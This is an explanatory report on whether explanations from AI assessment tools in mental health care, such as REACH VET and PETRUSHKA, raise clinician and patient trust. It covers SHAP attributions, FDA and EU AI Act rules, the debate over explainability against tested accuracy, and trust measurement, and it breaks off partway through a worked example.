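# Do explanations from AI assessment tools improve clinician and user trust in mental health care?

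## AI assessment tools and the explanations they give

AI assessment tools in mental health care use a trained model to estimate something a clinician would otherwise have to judge, such as how severe a person's symptoms are, how likely a suicide attempt is, which antidepressant might suit, or how well a therapist handled a session. Some tools give the result to a clinician, along with information or a recommendation about the patient, and the clinician makes the decision. Hospitals call this clinical decision support. Other tools give the result directly to the person it concerns.

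Many of these tools also display an explanation, meaning anything shown with a result to account for it. It may be a list of the inputs that most affected the result, a quotation from the patient's record or a paragraph of prose. Developers hope that clinicians and patients will trust a tool more if they can see reasons for its results. Researchers disagree about whether explanations increase trust and, separately, about whether the tools deserve that trust.

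### The kinds of tool

The most established tools predict risk from health records. Since 2017 the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the health system of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, has used a program called REACH VET to look for patients at risk of suicide. *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report to Congress by the federal audit office, GAO, describes how it works. Once a month, staff run a model over the electronic records of veterans in VHA care. The model GAO examined used 61 variables, including past suicide attempts and psychiatric diagnoses, down from 381 in the original. The 0.1% of patients with the highest estimated risk at each medical centre go on a list. In June 2021, the lists at the seven centres GAO looked at had between 16 and 46 people each. A coordinator finds a clinician for each patient, who must review the record for gaps in care, tell the veteran about the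 raised risk and discuss further help.

REACH VET is in clinical use at every VHA facility and had flagged more than 130,000 veterans by late 2025, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). McCarthy's slides from the VA's suicide prevention office, *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, show that the department introduced a new version of the model in June 2025. *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* lists the Mayo Clinic and Kaiser Permanente among other health systems that have turned to machine learning to predict suicide risk.

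Treatment-selection tools estimate how a particular patient would fare on each of several drugs. One such tool is PETRUSHKA, which the University of Oxford developed for depression and whose makers have published both the model and the screen. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025) describes its two-step calculation. The tool first predicts how severe the patient's symptoms would be after eight weeks on fluoxetine, using a model trained on the English primary care records of 187,757 people who took that drug. It then adds the expected difference between fluoxetine and each alternative, estimated from 130 randomised trials with about 40,000 participants. It uses a similar two-step method to estimate the chance that the patient will stop taking the drug and the chance of each side effect. Benefit, staying on the drug and side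 effects each count for a third of the final score, and the tool divides the side-effect third among nausea, weight gain, insomnia and other effects according to the patient's answers.

The patient and clinician go through the tool together in about three minutes. The screen shows three antidepressants, with up to five blue dots showing how strongly each is recommended. It also shows, as numbers and bars, the predicted chance of the side effects the patient most wants to avoid. The patient and clinician see the drug's name only after they have chosen it.

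In *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder*, Cipriani, Barros Parron Fernandes and colleagues report a trial of PETRUSHKA that randomised 540 patients at 47 sites. By week eight, 17% of the PETRUSHKA group had stopped their antidepressant, against 27% under usual care. The trial was not double-blind and a lot of data were missing, which the investigators say limits the result. Because the trial tested the whole package, it does not show the separate effect of the dots and bars. University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026) describes everyday NHS use as a future possibility, with long-term outcomes and cost-effectiveness to be studied first.

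Screening tools, which analyse what people say or how they say it, are at different stages of development. Canary Speech (2026) announced in June that its software, which analyses speech during telehealth visits as they happen, was available through Zoom's app marketplace. The announcement shows that clinics can get the product, but little else. Landon (2026), in *How AI can help with early schizophrenia diagnosis*, was still asking whether software can detect subtle differences in the speech of people with schizophrenia better than psychiatrists can. Tools that work from interviews are mostly prototypes. CHiRPE, which estimates psychosis risk from interview transcripts, has yet to be tested in clinics. PhippsBot, a text chat that would question new patients and write a report for the psychiatrist to read before the first interview, is also in development, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's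 *Psychiatry Department Leads on Setting High AI Standards* (2026). It only gathers information, and its designers insist that it gives no advice. Correll (2026), in *AI and the Future of Psychiatry*, describes a possible future in which patients complete interviews with an on-screen avatar at home before a visit.

Session-scoring tools assess the therapist. A human rater who codes recordings of motivational interviewing, a style of therapy that helps people resolve mixed feelings about change, needs about three months of training and up to two hours to code a twenty-minute recording, so nobody evaluates most sessions. In *Automated Evaluation Of Psychotherapy Skills Using Speech And Language Technologies*, Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues (2021) built a system that separates the two speakers in a raw recording, transcribes them, identifies the therapist and divides the speech into short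 units. It labels each unit (for example, as an open question, a reflection or unrequested advice) and rates the whole session from 1 to 5 on qualities such as empathy. They evaluated it on more than 5,000 recordings from an American university's counselling centre, where it was used to help train new therapists. Several of the researchers co-founded Lyssn, a company that develops such tools. CORE-MI, an earlier tool from some of the same researchers, gives therapists similar feedback.

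Mood-feedback tools give their readings directly to the user, without a clinician. The E-meter, a research prototype, rates the emotional tone of what a person writes. Products that offer broader support are moving towards ordinary care. Digital Health's *AI-guided mental health tool piloted at GP surgeries* (2025) covered one whose developer hoped for wider NHS adoption in 2026. But people now do much of their self-assessment with general-purpose chatbots that were not built for it. Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, warn that patients who use generative AI to assess their symptoms may mistake its output for professional advice and may be unable to judge its accuracy. Regulation lags behind this use. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a status page from an app vendor, checked the 1,614 AI-enabled devices that the US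 Food and Drug Administration had authorised and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition among them as of late September.

### Why psychiatry is a hard case

Psychiatrists who doubt a tool's result mostly cannot order a test to check it, as doctors in much of medicine can. Diagnosis depends heavily on what patients report about their experience and how clinicians interpret it, and McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022) note in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* that the long search for reliable biological markers has not solved the problem. Some clinicians and scientists think the diagnostic categories are so mixed that two people could receive the same diagnosis without sharing a single symptom. Slides on precision psychiatry in the NHS, from a 2025 meeting of ISCTM, a society concerned with clinical trial methods, list no biomarkers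 for personalising treatment. The blood tests they do list, for lithium levels and a dangerous side effect of clozapine, are for keeping treatment safe.

The standard for judging whether a tool is right is therefore usually another human judgement. A trial of a different antidepressant tool relied on human judgement at each stage. *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)* (Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues, 2025) tested software that ranks antidepressants by the patient's predicted chance of remission. Patients entered the trial when their treating clinician diagnosed major depression and a second person, who did not know which group the patient was in, confirmed the diagnosis with a structured interview. Remission meant a score below 11 on a depression scale, which a rater filled in after another interview. To qualify, each rater had to conduct a practice interview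 and reach a severity rating that agreed with an experienced person's. These checks are about as careful as the field allows, but they all depend on agreement between people. When a tool and a good clinician disagree about whether someone is depressed, no further measurement can establish which was right.

A model that learns from such ratings also learns their errors. An accuracy of 90% means the model matched the raters nine times in ten. If the raters tend to miss depression in patients who describe it as back pain, the model will probably miss it too, and the accuracy figure will not reflect these missed cases.

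Patients' own reports can also miss suicide risk. According to VHA data in McCarthy's slides, 72% of suicides occurred among patients who had screened negative for suicidal thoughts on a standard questionnaire. This is a large part of the argument for models that use patient records.

Deaths by suicide can be verified, but they are rare. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* found that the model missed 98.1% of the deaths by suicide, and that only 0.05% of the patients it classed as high risk, about one in 2,000, died that way. An individual clinician could act on flags for a whole career without learning from experience whether they were accurate. Flags can also lead to extra help that keeps a veteran alive, and that outcome looks the same as a false alarm.

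The reasons a tool gives for a result are even harder to check than the result itself. McCradden and colleagues illustrate this with two examples. If software diagnosed a collapsed lung from an X-ray but highlighted the shoulder as its reason, any doctor could see the mistake. But if a tool rated a patient at high risk of suicide and gave "history of suicidality" as the reason, the explanation would sound right, as it would for many other patients. The clinician could not look at anything that would establish that this history matters to the patient's present state.

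### What a tool can show beside its result

The commonest explanation in research on these tools is a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the result. Take an invented tool that estimates the chance that a person's depression will return within a year. Across the patients it was built on, the average estimate is 20%. For one patient it gives 35%, and the screen accounts for the difference:

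| | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average risk | 20 |
| Poor sleep | +12 |
| Missed appointments | +8 |
| Steady work | −5 |
| This patient's estimated risk | 35 |

The shares have to add up to the gap between the average and the patient's own result, here 15 points. Deciding how big each share should be takes some work because inputs interact. The usual method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff fairly among the players of a game.

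SHAP starts from the average estimate, as if the tool knew nothing about the patient, and adds the facts one at a time. If poor sleep alone would raise the estimate from 20% to 30%, and missed appointments alone would raise it to 26%, the two together might raise it to 40%. That is an increase of 20 points, four more than the 10 and 6 they add separately. Sleep adds 10 points if it goes in first and 14 if it goes in after the appointments. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so sleep gets 12 points. The appointments add 6 or 10, so they get 8. Steady work takes off 5 points whenever it enters, so its share is −5.

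With three inputs, this calculation takes about a minute by hand. The REACH VET model that GAO examined has 61 inputs, which give more than two quintillion combinations, so software either samples them or uses shortcuts that the model's form permits. When the input is text, the shares go to words or fragments of words, as Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CHiRPE*, and a single interview can yield thousands of them.

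These numbers depend on the comparison group, which is easy to miss. If the same patient were compared with patients recently discharged from hospital, whose average risk might be 50%, the shares would have to add up to minus 15 percentage points. The screen would then seem to explain why the patient's risk was low instead of high, even though neither the patient nor the model had changed.

More important, the figures describe the model's output, not the causes of the patient's illness. "Missed appointments +8" means that, by SHAP's accounting, the missed appointments in the record raise the model's estimate by 8 points. Getting the patient to every appointment would not necessarily lower the risk of relapse by 8 points. The patient may be missing appointments because the depression is already coming back, or because the bus route changed. Poor sleep may well contribute to relapse, but its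 figure of 12 is not evidence either way. The chart's layout makes it easy for clinicians to misread it as a treatment plan.

SHAP is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a second method produces it after the model has given its result. The alternative is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow from inputs to output. The 61-variable REACH VET model came fairly close. It was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. Anyone with the weights could redo the calculation for a given veteran and see exactly what drove the result. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes the new version, an ensemble (a combination of several models) that uses 650 predictors and that its developers built on data from more than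 7 million veterans. It identifies cases better than its predecessor did, but it is too complex to follow by hand, so an explanation of why it listed a particular veteran would in practice have to be post-hoc.

Attributions and weights are only part of the range. For the same patient at 35%, a screen could carry any of these instead, or several at once:

| Form | What the clinician might see |
|---|---|
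| Similar past patients | Of the 60 past patients with the closest records, 21 relapsed within a year |
| Uncertainty estimate | 35%, with a plausible range from 22% to 50% |
| Quoted passage | A line from a March clinic note: "awake most nights" |
| Written rationale | A paragraph by a language model that connects the broken sleep and missed visits to relapse |
| System information | The patients the model learned from, its error rate and its intended use |

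Explanations that point to similar past patients suit the way clinicians already talk about cases, but somebody has to decide what counts as similar. Sixty people of the same age and diagnosis may be a poor guide if the important fact about this patient is a recent bereavement that the record has no field for.

An uncertainty estimate may be the most useful information on the screen for a clinician deciding how much weight to put on a number, even though it gives no reasons for that number. In internal testing, the PETRUSHKA model's predictions of symptoms on fluoxetine were off by an average of 4.56 points on a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27. The blue dots don't show this error. They show how strongly the tool recommends a drug after combining benefit, staying on treatment and side effects. In Flemotomos and colleagues' system, the therapist gets an error message instead of scores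 if the recording is too noisy or the software cannot tell the two voices apart.

Their system also lets the therapist go from a score to the transcript, find the sentences the software labelled as reflections, and play the audio. The developers expect this to increase trust. It at least lets a therapist catch a wrong label, which would not be possible with only an empathy score of 3. However, a quoted passage shows only that the words are in the record, not how much they affected the result.

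This applies even more to written rationales. A language model can write a fluent, clinically sensible rationale for almost any result, and it may not be the model that produced the result. Written rationales read more like a colleague's reasoning than other forms of explanation do, so it is especially hard to judge their faithfulness, the degree to which they report what actually drove the output, just by reading them.

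Unlike everything else in the two tables, system information is the same for every patient. Examples are that REACH VET ran for years on 61 variables from the health record and that PETRUSHKA gives equal weight to benefit, staying on treatment and side effects. Such facts help a hospital decide whether to buy a tool and help a clinician decide when to be wary of it, for instance when a patient is unlike those it was trained on. They do not explain why a particular patient got 35%. McCradden and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Marzyeh Ghassemi and others, argue that with current post-hoc methods a clinician cannot reliably tell whether an explanation concerns the patient in question or the model's general behavior. If they are right, some of what appears on screen as a reason for one patient's result is actually system information.

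Trust in a tool is different from the tool's trustworthiness and from reliance on it. Trust is a person's belief that the tool is good enough to depend on. Trustworthiness depends on how well the tool performs and for whom, whatever anyone believes about it. Reliance is whether the clinician acts on the tool's advice. A persuasive display can raise trust without making the tool more accurate, and people can act on the advice of a tool they do not trust. By September 2021, according to McCarthy, VHA clinicians were evaluating the care of 99% of the veterans REACH VET flagged. VHA guidance requires these evaluations, so the figure is no evidence that the clinicians trusted the model.

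## Three views on explanations and trust

Researchers and ethicists hold roughly three views on whether an AI tool should have to explain its results. Some think clinicians and patients should see why a tool reached each result. Others think people should base their trust in a tool on how well it does in tests, and that today's explanations mostly give people a false sense of understanding. A third group doubts that there is a general answer, since the same explanation can help one user and distract another. Most of the debate is about medicine as a whole, though psychiatric drugs come up surprisingly often.

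Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers that argue for or against a need for explanations in clinical AI. They found no consensus, and no movement towards one over the six years the papers span. Two philosophers came up repeatedly. Luciano Floridi and his co-authors had proposed adding explicability, for AI, to the four traditional principles of medical ethics (autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice). Alex John London had argued in 2019 that accuracy matters more than explainability.

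### The case for showing reasons

Clinicians answer for their decisions, whatever software they consulted. Suppose a psychiatrist sends a patient home partly because a tool rated the risk of suicide as low, and the patient makes an attempt that night. In court, the psychiatrist can show that the tool is accurate on average, but not why it was reasonable to believe its rating of this patient, and the family's lawyer can reply that the attempt proves the rating wrong. Blackman and Veerapen found arguments of this kind throughout the papers they reviewed. A related worry is that clinicians will do whatever the tool recommends to avoid blame.

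When a clinician disagrees with a tool that gives no reasons, she cannot tell whether it has picked up something she missed or made a mistake. Psychiatry usually has no further test to settle the matter, so the argument for explanations is stronger there than in most of medicine.

Opponents reply that courts ask whether a clinician acted with reasonable skill and care, not whether she knew how her equipment worked, and that few doctors could explain how an MRI scanner works. Blackman and Veerapen side with the opponents but find the MRI comparison weak, because the radiologists who read the scans do understand the physics. They instead compare black boxes with clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, and doctors follow or override them every day. But guidelines normally come with a discussion of the evidence that a doctor who disagrees can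 read, which is quite close to what defenders of explanation want from software.

Patients also have to agree to treatment. Astromske, Peicius and Astromskis (2021) point out that legal disputes over consent now depend on whether the patient had enough information to decide competently, and that people can hardly contest a decision without knowing how it was made. Other defenders think a doctor who can explain an upsetting diagnosis, such as a first diagnosis of schizophrenia, may prevent denial and preserve some of the patient's dignity. The usual answer is that consent has never required an explanation of mechanisms, only of risks and benefits. Blackman and Veerapen cite estimates that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms, and doctors still treat them with their consent.

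The other main argument is that a visible reason lets people catch errors. In the standard example, a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of a bad outcome had learned that asthma lowered it, because hospitals had been giving asthmatic patients intensive care and they had done well as a result. Anyone who used the model to decide who could go home might have sent away people who needed that care. London replies that the model was right about how asthmatic patients do under ordinary treatment, and would have learned the danger of leaving them untreated if its data had covered treatment. That is fair, but someone had to see what the model had learned before anyone could tell whether it predicted risk with or without treatment. Developers could do that before a hospital used the tool, so the example supports inspecting models more than showing reasons beside every patient's result.

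McCradden and colleagues describe a hypothetical patient who arrives at a psychiatric emergency department with distressing suicidal thoughts and asks for treatment. A model rates the patient as unlikely to need urgent care because the record contains an old diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, and staff refer the patient back to outpatient services. They use this example to show how staff can give a score more weight than a patient's own account. The example also supports the argument for explanations, because a clinician who saw that the old diagnosis had lowered the score could have objected that it was weak evidence of the patient's condition that night.

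Defenders hope that reasons will expose unfairness in the same way, especially where a tool helps to ration care. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a model trained on biased records will be biased whether or not it gives reasons. That is true, but defenders claim that reasons help people find the bias, not that they prevent it.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reviewed the doubts about the reliability of explanation methods and still argued that these methods have a place in medicine.

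### What American and European rules require

Regulators have accepted part of the case for showing reasons. In the United States, software that lets clinicians see the basis for its advice can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions set by the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, gives the agency's current interpretation of them. Its 2022 interpretation had drawn criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

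To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or signals from instruments. It must work from medical information and support a health professional with recommendations. The fourth condition, which concerns explanation, is that the professional must be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

In its nonbinding advice on meeting that condition, the FDA says developers should state the tool's purpose and intended patients, list its inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it and on whom. Besides this system information, the agency wants the screen to show relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing data, and it thinks clinicians benefit from seeing how the tool's logic applied to that patient. In one of its examples, a breast-screening tool fails the condition partly because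 the clinician cannot find out which variables most influenced the recommendation.

In another example, an imagined tool ranks depression treatments by their results in a database of clinical studies and shows the clinician which facts from the patient's record it uses. It still fails because it does not supply the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. PETRUSHKA's dots alone would probably not be enough either.

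A tool that fails the condition can still reach the market, but it counts as a device and its developer has to meet the rules for devices. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) noted in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that a substantial proportion of the AI devices the FDA had cleared or approved were black boxes, meaning that nobody can follow them from input to output. American developers can therefore either show clinicians the basis for a recommendation or go through device regulation.

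Some developers do not have that choice. Software that makes recommendations to patients is a device regardless of what it shows them, although the FDA has separate policies for some of these products, including low-risk wellness software. Tools for urgent decisions also fail the fourth condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough or recited sentences is a device too, and the FDA would presumably treat a tool that diagnosed depression from the sound of a voice the same way.

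The FDA connects the fourth condition to automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. It expects clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation to use their own judgement. Experiments with deliberately wrong advice can test this assumption.

The European Union's AI Act has broader rules, but most of those that matter here do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 13* (online edition, text as of 27 July 2026) sets out the Act's main transparency rule. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, but they must describe its capacity to provide information that explains its output only "where applicable". This seems to allow a well-documented system that cannot explain its output. The European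 Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware that they may over-rely on it.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. National Law Review includes medical devices among these products. Manufacturers had wanted the AI rules for their products to be applied through existing device law, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), but medical devices stayed under the high-risk requirements.

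The Act gives patients less than it gives hospitals. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so it excludes diagnostic tools that come under the Act purely as medical devices. Annex III includes emotion recognition, so the right might cover some tools that judge mood from a voice. The July regulation left Article 86's start date unchanged but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the right probably applies to few systems until December 2027.

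AlgoSoc points out that Article 86 also does not apply where the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already entitles a person to an explanation. Lawyers disagree about how often the GDPR does so. Some of those in Blackman and Veerapen's review think its only mention of a right to an explanation of an individual decision is in a recital, an introductory passage that is not legally binding.

### The case for tested accuracy

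Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to win clinicians' trust, make tools transparent or reduce bias when decisions concern individual patients. An explanation may show which input affected the result, but the clinician has to guess how the model used it, and people tend to assume the model used it as they would. Ghassemi and her co-authors recommended thorough testing instead, on the developer's data and on data from elsewhere, and warned against making explanations a requirement.

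Babic and colleagues similarly argued against a legal duty to explain. At present, the only reasons a law could require from a black box are post-hoc ones. These leave users thinking they understand the tool better, though they have learned little about how it works. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding", as quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

McCradden and colleagues applied these doubts to psychiatry, where a clinician often can't check whether a plausible reason is the right one. They also cite research in which clinicians tended to see explanations as a way to justify their decisions. This is a problem for the argument from responsibility, because a convincing reason in the patient's notes protects the clinician whether or not it had anything to do with the result.

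Supporters of the accuracy-first view rely heavily on a comparison with drugs. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials show that it works, though nobody fully knows how. McCoy, Brenna and colleagues (2022) add paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin, many antidepressants and gastric bypass surgery. London concludes that opaque decisions are already routine in medicine, and that careful testing is often more reliable than the theories offered to explain its results.

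Convincing theories have also done a lot of harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats increased deaths from irregular heartbeats among people who had had a heart attack, although in theory the drugs should have protected them.

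Critics of the comparison say that trial results carry over between hospitals much better for drugs than for models. A drug trial tests one fixed substance for a stated condition, but a model's performance can fall sharply when the patients, equipment or record-keeping change, even between hospitals in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease beat specialists during development but could not grade many of the images taken at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was so poor. Developers also replace models, whereas a drug such as lithium stays the same, and good results for one version of a model do not guarantee good results for the next. The VHA, for example, has changed its suicide model twice.

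A doctor who prescribes lithium knows why she chose it for this patient, even if she cannot say how it works. She might hesitate to prescribe it if the trials included few people of the patient's age or ethnicity. With a black-box AI tool, she does not know which facts about the patient affected the result.

Blackman and Veerapen argue that a clinician can compare her patient with the people in the model's training data, as she would with those in a drug trial. They are right that this doesn't require an explanation of the individual result, but it does require detailed information about the system and ongoing testing wherever the tool is used. The comparison with drugs therefore works best for developers and hospitals that do this work. In psychiatry, they also need a standard to test the tool against, and for many tools that standard is another clinician's opinion.

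Blackman and Veerapen also argue mathematically that allowing only explainable models can never raise the highest accuracy available for a task, because those models are a subset of all the models that could do it. This is correct, but it compares the best possible models rather than the ones developers build. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that deep learning models, which are among the hardest to interpret, necessarily predict better than interpretable ones. The argument also does not apply to post-hoc explanations, because adding one does not change the model.

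Still, where the black box is more accurate, refusing it harms some patients' health. London made this argument against preferring a less accurate human as well as a less accurate model, and it is harder to dismiss now than it was in 2019. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reported on a study in the journal *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO outscored generalist physicians on simulated cases that both worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. These were general medical cases with known diagnoses to mark the answers against. The results are not evidence about diagnosing a depressed patient by interview, but they make a blanket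 preference for human judgement difficult to defend.

A weakness of the accuracy-first view is its reliance on the clinician. Blackman and Veerapen accept that European fundamental rights rule out black boxes that decide on their own, but they are comfortable with one that advises, because a clinician will weigh its output against everything else she knows. Yet they also argue against the idea that explanations help people correct errors by citing evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. If that evidence is sound, clinicians may also be an unreliable safeguard for tools without explanations.

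### The case that it depends

An accurate prediction helps a patient only if someone acts sensibly on it. Some defenders of explanation therefore conclude that a slightly less accurate model could do patients more good if clinicians understood it better. Others no longer look for a general rule. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity is a problem insofar as it hinders two practical aims: ensuring that a model works beyond the data it learned from, and helping clinicians and machines decide well together. He examines post-hoc explanation, reliance on tested performance and interpretable models as competing remedies. On this approach, a hospital should first identify what could go wrong with a particular tool, then ask which remedy would help.

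The tools already in use differ enough to make this plausible. A VHA clinician who reviews a patient flagged by REACH VET has the whole record, and a list of the main risk factors could show her where to start reading. A patient and a doctor who spend three minutes with PETRUSHKA may care more about weight gain than about how the model weighted its inputs. A therapist in training can learn from the exact sentence the software labelled as unrequested advice. Someone who checks a mood rating alone at night has no clinician to ask what it means.

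In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) found from interviews with 14 intensive-care clinicians that explanations mattered most in complex or unfamiliar situations. They expect explanations to matter less as users gain experience with a tool. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with Dutch clinicians and AI experts and found that clinicians' needs varied with their role and setting, and that they mostly wanted to know what to do with a result. As far as the two papers indicate, neither group of interviewees worked in mental health. What people say in an interview is also weak evidence of what they would do with a patient.

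Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. Blackman and Veerapen are less concerned because they think explanations are for the clinician, who can put them into ordinary language for the patient, as with a lab result. That works for a tool used in a clinic, but not for software that gives its readings directly to the user.

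The view that "it depends" is also very hard to refute, because almost any result will fit it unless its supporters say in advance what the effect depends on. Rahman and colleagues do make a testable prediction that explanations should matter most to people who are new to a tool and less to those who know it well. If long-term users needed explanations just as much, that part of the view would be wrong.

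### What they disagree about

Part of this dispute is about values. No experiment can settle whether a hospital owes a patient a reason for a decision, or how much accuracy that reason is worth. But each side also relies on claims about what happens when people use these tools, and those are open to evidence:

- Do people trust a tool more when it gives reasons, and does their trust then follow its accuracy? Defenders of explanation hope for both. Critics such as Babic and colleagues expect people to feel that they understand the tool when they don't.
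- Do reasons help clinicians reject wrong advice? The FDA's fourth condition assumes that reviewing the basis for a recommendation protects their judgement. Critics think that a plausible reason can make a wrong answer more persuasive.
- Do the reasons on the screen match what actually drove the result for this patient? If they don't, the arguments from responsibility, consent and error-catching all lose much of their force.
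- How much accuracy, if any, do developers give up when they build a model that people can follow?
- Does a tool that did well in tests stay accurate with new patients in a new clinic, and would anyone there notice if it didn't?
- Do the effects of an explanation vary much with the user's experience, the difficulty of the case and the form of the explanation? If they are about the same everywhere, a general rule would do.
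- Do any of these effects last once people have used a tool for months?

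## How trust is measured

When researchers report that an explanation raised trust, they may mean that people rated the tool higher on a questionnaire, spoke well of it in an interview or followed its advice more often. These results may not agree, because following a tool's advice depends on more than trust. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) list time pressure, the risk involved and people's confidence in their own judgement among the other influences.

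### Asking people

The quickest method is to ask a single question, such as "How much do you trust this tool?", with answers from 1 to 7. Researchers can repeat it after every patient to see whether trust changes. But they can't tell whether someone who answers 4 was thinking of the tool's accuracy, the company that made it or AI in general.

A single general question about trust also can't show how trust differs between situations. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a survey of 57 clinicians, 75% trusted AI for stable patients on a ward but 44% trusted it for critically ill patients in intensive care. Similarly, a psychiatrist might trust a tool to suggest a first antidepressant but not to judge whether a patient can safely go home.

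Scales combine the answers to several statements, so one oddly worded statement matters less. Jian, Bisantz and Drury developed the best-known scale in 2000 for automated systems of all kinds, starting from people's ratings of words connected with trust and distrust. Some of its twelve statements are favourable, for example that the system is reliable or dependable, and others are unfavourable, for example that it is deceptive or that the user is wary of it.

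Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether distrust is simply the absence of trust, which would let researchers reverse the unfavourable answers and add everything into one score. Their 1,485 participants watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The answers did not fit a single score and fitted better as two, one for trust and one for distrust. A psychiatrist who finds a risk model dependable but is suspicious of its maker could score high on both, and a single total would not distinguish her from a colleague with no strong views.

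In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) found the twelve-item scale valid and reliable for AI. They also tested a short form, because twelve questions are often too many to ask repeatedly. Their findings support using the questions, but not necessarily adding all the answers into one score.

Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) developed a scale to measure people's trust in health advice they get directly from software (*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*). They point out that earlier scales covered only general trust in technology and how trustworthy the technology seemed.

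Many researchers measure trust using statements they write themselves or borrow from other fields. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants rated statements such as "I trust the medical decisions made in this situation." The decisions came from a clinician with AI support, so the rating combines trust in the clinician with trust in the tool. Participants also reported how likely they were to follow the advice, but their answers don't show whether they would actually follow it.

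A high trust score can also reflect too much trust. *The Mediation of AI Trust on AI Uncertainties and AI Competence*, a study of nurses, used an eight-item scale that includes the statement "I would rely on AI without hesitation." A nurse who fully agrees gets the top score on that item, but her patients would be safer if she hesitated when the tool looked wrong. The scale's internal consistency was very high (0.94 out of 1), which means that nurses who agreed with one item tended to agree with the others, but this doesn't show whether they were right to trust the tool.

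Scales also tend to measure what people think of a tool more than how they feel about it. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies of practising clinicians. All ten measured trust mainly as a belief about the tool's clarity and technical ability, and only two also measured emotional trust. The rating scales had five, six, seven or ten points, and some studies used interviews instead.

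Interviews can reveal things that ratings would miss. In one of the studies Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, Naiseh and colleagues interviewed 16 physicians and pharmacists about AI support for prescribing in cancer care. Some participants skipped the explanations because they found them repetitive, complicated or irrelevant. Others looked at them only to confirm what they had already decided. If the participants who skipped the explanations had instead filled in a questionnaire, they would still have received a trust score, and researchers might have attributed it to explanations those participants hadn't read.

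The weakness of interviews is that the findings depend on how researchers interpret what participants say. Naiseh and colleagues classed participants as having high or low trust only if they behaved consistently across five types of explanation, and a looser rule would have changed the number of people in each group. In another study in the review, on drug-resistant infections in intensive care, clinicians reported that explanations increased their trust, but the researchers did not clearly report how they measured trust or how many clinicians took part.

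### Watching what people do

Most behavioural studies have people decide twice, first alone and then after seeing the tool's advice. Suppose a clinician judges whether each of 100 hypothetical patients needs urgent follow-up, yes or no. The tool is right about 80 of them, and the clinician's first answers are right about 70:

| | Clinician right at first | Clinician wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
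| Tool right | 60 | 20 |
| Tool wrong | 10 | 10 |

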